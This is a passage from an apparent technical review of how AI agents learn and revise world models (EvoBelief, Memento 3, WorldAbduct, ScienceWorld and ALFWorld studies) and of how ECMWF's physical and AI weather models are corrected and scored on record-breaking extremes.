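In five of the 24 versions, the agent could measure the relevant property only through a radiation reading with random background noise, and EvoBelief failed all five. It completed 17 of the other 19. The sample is small, but these results suggest that the method depends on low-noise measurements.

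A bad record of outcomes can lead an agent to discard a correct rule, as happened in a related task where the agent had to find out which soil nutrients make a seed grow. In a pilot, EvoBelief found the right rule but then discarded it because nothing had grown in a patch of soil that had no seed in it. It completed none of the pilot's six tasks. The revised system counts an absence of growth against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. On new tasks, this version completed 9 of 12 normal cases and 10 of 12 harder ones. The best competitors completed 6 and 9, and these differences could be due to chance.

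### World models written as programs

Some agents write their world model as a computer program, which they can run to try out a plan before acting. In *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model keeps a rulebook in plain English and translates it into code. After a wrong prediction, the agent revises the rulebook, the code or both. It then replays all its past actions in the new program and accepts the program only if every recorded observation is reproduced exactly.

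Under exact replay, a program fails if it gets even one recorded step wrong. A program that gets 9,999 of 10,000 steps right is 99.99% accurate, but it fails until the agent can account for the last one. The check suits a world without randomness, which the method assumes. If chance affected the outcomes, a program could pass only by memorizing them.

Passing also doesn't show that the program is right about situations the agent hasn't met. Zhao and colleagues describe a game where every wall seen so far has been in column 7. The rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both fit the whole record, but they predict different things once a wall appears elsewhere. The agent therefore favours short rulebooks and programs. An extended version keeps several world models that fit the record and picks one at random for each plan, which makes the agent more likely to reach a situation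 that proves one of them wrong. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) also uses simplicity as a guide, by repeatedly prompting its agent to replace special cases in its code with general rules.

Zhao and colleagues tested their agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to work out the rules for themselves. It completed every level with 44% as many actions as the human baseline.

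But a good agent may not need such a program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of an agent on the same games, using two language models at two levels of effort. With GPT-5.5, an agent that only had to keep written notes scored higher than one that also had to maintain a program. The version that had to simplify its program and check it by exact replay scored highest in all four settings, but its lead was sometimes narrow and it used far more computing resources. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with written notes also completed every level. These games are an easier demonstration set, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released after they were, so Rodionov concludes only that agents have mastered the public games.

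In *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026), a large language model writes a world model, in the form of a program, for a smaller, faster model to use. The large model revises this program when a real outcome contradicts a prediction, and it also writes advice and memory programs. Across nine pairs of models and six sets of tasks, this support lowered the small model's success rate in 7 of 54 comparisons. With one pair, success on ALFWorld rose from 46% to 86%. With another, success on a navigation game fell from 29% to 26%, even though that pair's large model was the best of the three large models at playing the game itself.

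### Side effects that appear later

All these agents learn from the difference between a prediction and the next observation, but that observation may not show any damage the action caused. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that assigns a piece of equipment to an employee named Alice. The software reports success but doesn't mention that the assignment also changed the equipment's priority. Because of the new priority, a later transfer breaks company policy.

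After a task, WorldAbduct reads the whole record of it and looks for values that changed without a visible cause. It lists earlier actions that could have caused each change, then tries them in a fresh copy of the office software. Only rules that pass this test enter the agent's world model. In a simulated office, the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking policy was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best competing method for improving agents. The method also learned from an evaluator that checked whether each task had succeeded, and real offices often have nothing comparable.

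### Retraining the world model

A team can keep training a neural network on what the agent observes instead of editing rules or code. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this while training an agent on ScienceWorld. The agent proposes several actions, and the world model predicts what the agent would see after each one. Another network estimates the chance of success from there, and training makes the agent more likely to choose the better actions.

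The researchers retrained the world model after every round of play in three runs and kept the original model in a fourth. They recorded how often each model predicted the next observation exactly and how many of the episode-ending steps it predicted. An episode can end because the agent has completed the task or ruined it, for example by picking the wrong object as its answer.

| Training rounds | Updated model, exact predictions | Updated model, endings foreseen | Fixed model, exact predictions | Fixed model, endings foreseen |
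| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13–24 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 51% |
| 25–36 | 86% | 73% | 80% | 52% |
| 37–48 | 86% | 74% | 74% | 50% |
| 49–60 | 85% | 75% | 68% | 49% |

The fixed model got worse because the agent learned to do new things, which led to situations the model hadn't been trained on. Updating the model prevented this decline. But even the updated model missed about a quarter of the endings, which its overall accuracy of about 85% doesn't show.

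The overall figure can be misleading. In the first row, the two models were only 3 percentage points apart in exact predictions but 23 points apart in endings foreseen. Endings have little effect on the average because each episode has only one. If one step in 20 ended an episode, a model that went from foreseeing 74% of endings to foreseeing none would lose at most 3.7 points of overall accuracy.

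Those few predictions were among the most useful. Late in training, the researchers looked at pairs of actions where one had led to success and the other to failure. When the updated model predicted that one of the two actions would end the episode, the system preferred the successful action about 95% of the time. When the model predicted that neither would, the system did so 55% of the time, close to chance.

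The agent also completed fewer test tasks when its world model stayed fixed, at 39% compared with an average of 47% for the three runs with updates. An agent trained without a world model also completed 39%. Only one run used a fixed model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

More training can't remove every forecasting error. In a separate test on ALFWorld, a trained world model exactly predicted about 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Earlier observations don't determine what is in an unopened drawer, so the best forecast is a set of probabilities for what might be inside.

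The full method also checks how reliable its forecasts are. In each round, it tries different actions from the same starting point and tests the earlier predictions against the real results. Training then gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have often been right. The agent completed 55% of the test tasks in one run with this check, and 44% in one run that gave every comparison full weight.

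### Whether better predictions cause better actions

When an agent does better after learning to predict its surroundings, the predictions may not be the reason. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training three copies of a language model on the game ALFWorld. They rewarded the first for predicting what really happened next, the second for matching an observation from a different moment in the game, and the third according to a coin flip. All three then played the game with a list of possible actions to choose from.

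| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction, but the model kept almost 90% of the gain in single-attempt success. When the agents had to write their own actions without a list, the copy trained on true observations scored 9%, compared with about 14% for the other two.

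Much of the benefit seems to have come from the agent looping less and producing valid actions more often. The untrained agent spent 25% of its steps in loops and produced no valid action on 63% of steps. After any of the three kinds of training, those figures fell to 2–3% and 14–20%.

The audit used one small language model for these tests, and it covers agents that practise prediction during training but not agents that consult a world model when they choose an action. Some evidence suggests that correct predictions help when an agent uses them to choose. In MiniGrid, a version of EvoBelief that learned rules but could not carry out plans based on them solved 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full system. In an ALFWorld experiment by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, training an agent on the actions that the world model and the success estimates favoured raised its success from 57% to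 65%. Its success did not change when it was trained on whichever action it proposed most often. A team that credits its world model for a rise in task success should run controls like these, since the rise doesn't show that the model is good.

### Harm that happens only once

The simulations in these studies mostly give quick, clear results, and the agent can try again after a failure. Agents that do real work may have to learn from a rare and damaging event.

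EvoBelief can rely on a rule about an effect only after observing that effect in at least two episodes. If an action deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 tasks, the agent would carry out an average of 20,000 such tasks before observing two deletions. An experiment might provide the evidence sooner, but it would put more files at risk. Wang and colleagues suggest strict risk limits or human approval for experiments whose effects can't be undone. Testing in a copy, as WorldAbduct does, is safer, provided the copy behaves like the original.

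The agent can conclude much too quickly that an action is safe. If an action does harm one time in 1,000, the first two attempts have a 99.8% chance of going well, and two good results could be enough to validate a rule that the action is safe. By the bound used earlier for clean tests, ruling out a risk that high would take about 3,000 attempts without harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that where chance plays a part, the system would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

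Restricting the agent takes less evidence than changing its model, as with the hospital's intensive care forecasts, so one deletion could be enough reason to make the agent ask a person before it repeats the action. The office agent already has a program that checks every proposed action and can block it, and this program could enforce the restriction. Results on ALFWorld and MiniGrid can't show whether such a precaution is worthwhile, because their success rates count every failed task equally, however much damage the agent did.

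## Weather forecasting as a complete case

Weather services have compared their forecasts with the actual weather every day for decades, whereas the agents in the previous section learn from a small number of tasks. The services correct their estimate of the present weather several times a day, and every year or so they revise the model that predicts how the weather will change.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes detailed records of both. Its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates how air, heat and moisture move. In February 2025, ECMWF also began full operation of AIFS, an AI model that learned from past weather.

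### Correcting the estimate of the present

A forecast has to start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere, but instruments measure only scattered parts of it. *Data assimilation* fills the gaps by combining new measurements with the latest forecast for the same moment.

Suppose the forecast for noon in one town is 20 °C, and such forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The town's thermometer reads 23 °C, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C. The corrected temperature $x_a$ is

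$$x_a = x_f + K(y - x_f), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

Here $x_f$ is the forecast, $y$ is the reading, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ are their standard deviations. The weight $K$ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the corrected temperature is 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4 °C. If the two errors are independent and unbiased, the corrected value has a standard deviation of about 0.9 °C, which is lower than that of either the forecast or the thermometer alone.

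The weight depends on the assumed error sizes, which a service can check against its records. In the example, the squared gap between reading and forecast should average 4 + 1 = 5. If it averages 10, at least one of the assumed errors is too small. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECMWF reduced its assumed forecast errors by 16% while tuning an upgrade. The same reduction in the example would lower the weight on the thermometer from 0.80 to 0.74.

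ECMWF estimates the state of the whole atmosphere at once using 4D-Var, a method that searches for the state that best fits both the previous forecast and all the observations from a period of several hours. A reading at one place also corrects the estimate for nearby places, because forecast errors at neighbouring points tend to be similar.

Correcting the estimates doesn't change the model. If the model makes every clear night 2 °C too warm, the thermometer reading will lower each night's estimate by an average of 1.6 °C, but the forecast for the next clear night will still be 2 °C too warm. The corrections are still evidence of bias, since they would average zero if neither the model nor the thermometer were biased.

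### When a check rejects a real storm

Some readings are wrong because an instrument broke or a ship reported the wrong position. Weather services therefore compare each reading with the forecast and reject the reading if the gap is implausibly large.

Suppose a service forecasts an air pressure of 980 hPa at a ship. The forecast's error has a standard deviation of 3 hPa, and the error of the ship's barometer has a standard deviation of 1 hPa. The difference between the forecast and the reading should then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 hPa. If the service rejects readings that differ from the forecast by more than five standard deviations, the limit is about 16 hPa. The ship reports 960 hPa, which is 20 hPa below the forecast, so the service discards the report.

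That is the right decision if the barometer is broken, but if a storm is deepening faster than the model predicted, the service has discarded its best evidence. Its estimate stays at 980, and the next forecast will probably miss the storm too. The limit is valid only if the forecast's error is of ordinary size, which is least likely in an extreme storm.

ECMWF uses a gentler rule for many instruments, which Christina Tavolato and Lars Isaksen described in 2015. Once a reading differs from the forecast by more than a set amount, its influence stops growing but doesn't drop to zero. If that amount is one standard deviation of the barometer's error, the ship's report moves the estimate from 980 to 971 hPa, so a single faulty barometer can still distort it. If a second ship nearby also reports 960, the two readings outweigh the forecast and the estimate falls to 962.

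A hospital that automatically deletes implausible laboratory values takes the same risk. It can save those values instead and look for clusters, because several instruments rarely break in the same place in the same hour.

### Revising the model

ECMWF releases new versions of the IFS in numbered cycles. Cycle 49r1 came into use on 12 November 2024, and the next main upgrade, Cycle 50r1, followed on 12 May 2026. Slides by Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) show that Cycle 50r1 was ready for implementation in September 2025. The months between then and its release were spent on testing and preparing users.

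Among other changes, Cycle 49r1 made fuller use of temperature readings from weather stations. ECMWF forecasts probabilities with an *ensemble*, about 50 runs of the model with slightly different starting conditions and small random changes to the physics. For winter temperatures in the northern hemisphere, the new cycle improved the ensemble's CRPS by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead. It also caused some individual runs to produce rather extreme weather, an unwanted effect that ECMWF noticed only after the release. Haiden and colleagues expected a later cycle to reduce the spread between runs again.

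A revision to one model can also cause errors in another. AIFS did very well at first, then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) calls this fault "rain pox" and traces it partly to a new IFS cycle, which changed the soil moisture values that AIFS starts from. AIFS had not changed, so a team that checked only its version number would have missed this cause. According to ECMWF, version 2 of the AIFS ensemble came into use on the same day as IFS Cycle 50r1.

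Many AI weather models also give forecasts that are too smooth, for reasons that matter a great deal for extremes. Haiden and colleagues found that unless developers retrain AI models on more recent data, their lead over physical models tends to shrink.

### ECMWF's scores

Haiden and colleagues' report covers both kinds of model. These are some of its results, as of September 2025:

| Measure | Result |
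| --- | --- |
| Physical ensemble's temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5 °C | About 3%, down from 7% twenty years earlier |
| Physical ensemble's wind forecasts with a CRPS above 4 metres per second | About 3%, down from almost 4% a few years earlier |
| Average error in a tropical cyclone's position, three days ahead (IFS) | Just under 150 km |
| Lead of AI models over the IFS for large-scale weather patterns | About a third of a day |

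The last row means that an AI forecast for five days and eight hours ahead is about as good as an IFS forecast for five days ahead. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* states that the ensemble version of AIFS beats the physical ensemble on most measures of accuracy and reliability.

The first two rows count large errors directly, so they don't improve when only the forecasts for easy days get better. Large temperature errors are about twice as common in winter as in summer.

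For severe weather, ECMWF publishes an Extreme Forecast Index, which compares the ensemble's forecast with what the model normally produces for that place and season. ECMWF judges the index by the same kind of AUC that researchers used for the sepsis models, and AUC doesn't test calibration. An event counts as extreme if it exceeds the weather station's 95th percentile, which happens on about one day in 20, and most such days are far from disasters.

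ECMWF has since developed more detailed "scorecards for extremes", described in *Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026). The scorecards use either a percentile or a fixed threshold, such as a wind speed that damages buildings anywhere. They separate results by season, how far ahead the forecast was made, and whether the land is flat or mountainous.

### The occasional very poor forecast

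Even a good model sometimes produces a forecast that is wrong across a whole continent. Mark Rodwell and colleagues at ECMWF studied these *busts* in 2013, using six-day forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern over Europe. They counted a forecast as a bust if its correlation with the actual pattern was below 40% and its error was above a fixed size. The second condition excluded quiet days, when a small error can make the correlation low.

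The researchers averaged the weather at the start of the busts and found a common pattern over North America. A trough of low pressure lay over the Rocky Mountains, with unstable air to the east where large clusters of thunderstorms form. The model represented the storms' effect on the jet stream poorly, and the error reached Europe several days later. The researchers would have missed the cause if they had looked only at European weather.

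A pattern found among failures still needs to be checked against all the days when it occurs, including those with good forecasts. If the pattern does raise the risk of a bad forecast, a better model of thunderstorms would help. Until there is one, the ensemble should at least spread out more on those days, so that users can see the forecast is uncertain.

### AI models and record-breaking weather

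Most AI weather models learn from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather made by applying data assimilation to old observations. The most widely used is ECMWF's ERA5. Record-breaking weather is a hard test for these models because it is more extreme than anything in their training data for that place and time of year.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest test of this. It compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Each model gives a single forecast, without probabilities.

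A record was any value on land outside Antarctica that went beyond the 1979–2017 ERA5 extreme for the same grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

Over all days in 2020, every AI model except Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all of them had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The AI models also predicted too few records.

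The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, so a service that used disagreement between them as a warning sign would miss many of these failures.

The counts overstate the amount of independent evidence, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells for several days. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they counted such events many times. However, they found the same result in 2018, and also when they kept only the largest record per month in each cell.

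### Does choosing records favour HRES?

Scoring forecasts only on days chosen by their outcomes can lead to the forecaster's dilemma, in which a model that exaggerates looks best. Zhang and colleagues discuss this problem and report several relevant analyses.

HRES had ordinary errors across all days and predicted about the right number of records, though slightly too many heat records at short lead times. Its advantage therefore did not come from constantly forecasting extremes.

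They also calculated *precision*, the share of forecast records that occurred, and *recall*, the share of actual records that a model predicted. They repeated this while shifting all of a model's forecasts up or down, which could compensate for forecasts that were merely too cautious. HRES still had higher precision at the same recall. This is their most convincing check because it counts both misses and false alarms.

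Another analysis used only cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again did better. Selecting cases by forecast avoids the dilemma, but here it also excludes every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, and those misses are the main concern.

Another problem is that the main comparison judged the models against different outcomes. It selected records in ERA5 and judged the AI models against ERA5, but it judged HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts its forecasts. The AI models were therefore judged against values chosen for being extreme, while HRES was judged against some milder values. When Zhang and colleagues judged HRES and the operational AI models against the same analysis, HRES still did better. The forecaster's dilemma probably doesn't explain their result, at least for these models.

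### Newer models that forecast probabilities

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair for another reason. Developers train most single-forecast AI models to minimize squared error, so these models predict the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather.

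Suppose tomorrow's temperature has an average of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 38 °C. The chance of a record is about 16%, but a model that forecasts the average will never predict one. This can explain why AI models forecast too few records. It doesn't fully explain their larger errors on record days, because a random draw from the same distribution would also average 36 °C on those days. Some of HRES's advantage must come from something else, such as its finer grid or an ability to forecast weather beyond past extremes.

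Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles. They tested WeatherGen, an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, and the newer WeatherNext 2 against ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physical ensemble whose average and spread they had recalibrated using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| Forecasts of heat records | Physical ensemble | Recalibrated | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
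| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Reference | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Actual records per record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every run in the ensemble, up to five days ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The recalibrated ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, but because it forecast far too many records. Anyone who counted only misses would have rated it as highly as WeatherNext 2.

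These results used ECMWF's operational analysis as the outcome. That analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physical ensemble did better on some measures. The choice of resolution rule can therefore change which model scores best, even for something as easy to measure as temperature. Because of this, Wessel and colleagues also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against those readings, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%.

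The two studies tested different models, so their results don't contradict each other. The newer AI ensembles gave better probabilities of record heat than the physical ensemble did in 2022, but that comparison did not cover cold or wind. ECMWF has since halved the grid spacing of its physical ensemble from 18 km to 9 km. Zhang and Engelke, who worked on the April study, told Physics World (2026) that they are now testing probabilistic AI models and suspect they will find similar limits.

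*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 journal papers and concluded that physical models are still better than AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather. The literature search, on 30 October, excluded preprints, and almost all the included tests on record-breaking weather used models that produce a single forecast. For extremes within the range of past weather, AI models were mostly better at forecasting temperature and often worse at forecasting the peak strength of storms.

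One study in the review calculated what forecasts of extreme heat, cold and wind are worth to users. HRES was more useful where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, because it correctly forecast more events, while AIFS was more useful where protection was expensive, because it gave fewer false alarms. The review also found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrids, such as physical forecasts corrected by a machine-learning model.

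### Rain that Dubai had never had

In April 2024, a 100 by 100 km area around Dubai received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast had forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and 41 mm eight days ahead. AIFS also did well. FuXi forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead.

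Similar storms had brought as much rain to other parts of the northern hemisphere, so GraphCast could have learned from those. To test this, the researchers capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in the training data, left Dubai's own data unchanged, and trained the model further. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the storm's winds and pressure correctly. GraphCast had therefore relied on rain elsewhere rather than extrapolating from Dubai's weaker storms.

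Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues had earlier found the same with cyclones. They trained a model called FourCastNet on data without any storms of Category 3 or above, and it could not forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there to some extent.

*AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, publicized this research in October 2026. Its title is fair only for weather that is new to one region but has occurred elsewhere. GraphCast even struggled with extremes like those in its training data. It forecast peaks of 30 to 60 mm for five storms that brought roughly 90 to 100 mm of rain, although the data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing, which blurs small areas of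 intense rain. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the Dubai storm fairly accurately, so the case doesn't show that AI is better.

### Hurricanes

AI models forecast a tropical cyclone's track well because large-scale winds steer the storm. They have been worse at forecasting its strength, which depends on a small core that a smooth forecast blurs. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, Messori and colleagues report that three AI models matched the main US physical model, GFS, on the storm's track but underestimated its winds.

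Google DeepMind responded to this weakness with a cyclone model that also learned from records of nearly 5,000 past storms. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model's five-day track forecasts were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for GFS, according to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. However, the season had only 13 named storms, and many did not last long enough to test a five-day forecast.

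The size of a track error is also a poor measure of the damage. A forecast that is off by 50 miles can put a city on the wrong side of a hurricane, while one that is off by 200 miles may not matter if the storm stays at sea.

### Why the loop works for weather

Weather forecasting has several advantages that most AI systems lack.

| Condition | Weather | Systems that lack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
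| Outcomes arrive soon | Within days | Mortgage models, which can wait years for a default |
| Outsiders can check the same outcomes | Services share observations and archives | Hospital models, robotaxis and chatbots, whose records are mostly private |
| The forecast doesn't change the outcome | A storm forecast has no effect on the storm | Sepsis alerts, which lead to treatment |
| The outcome is visible whatever anyone decides | It rains whether or not people stay at home | Fraud and bail models, where a blocked payment or a detention hides the outcome |

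The third condition also lets researchers test a new model fairly on old cases. Wessel and colleagues could score WeatherNext 2 on the weather of 2022 because no forecast had altered it. But if a hospital tests a new model on its 2022 patients, their outcomes will have depended partly on the old model's alerts. Testing an agent's new world model raises a related problem, since the old records cover only the actions the old agent chose.

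Weather services lose this advantage when they measure harm, because warnings change how much harm occurs. If a warning persuades people to leave a coast, fewer of them die, and the death count will make the storm look less dangerous than the forecast implied. Weather services can score their wind speed forecasts separately, but a hospital has no equivalent measurement that treatment doesn't affect.

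Google Maps comes closer to weather forecasting than most other systems do. It records how long a trip took as soon as the trip ends, and it has millions of trips to compare. But if it recommends a route to enough drivers, traffic on that route will slow down, and outsiders can't check its forecasts against the same trips.
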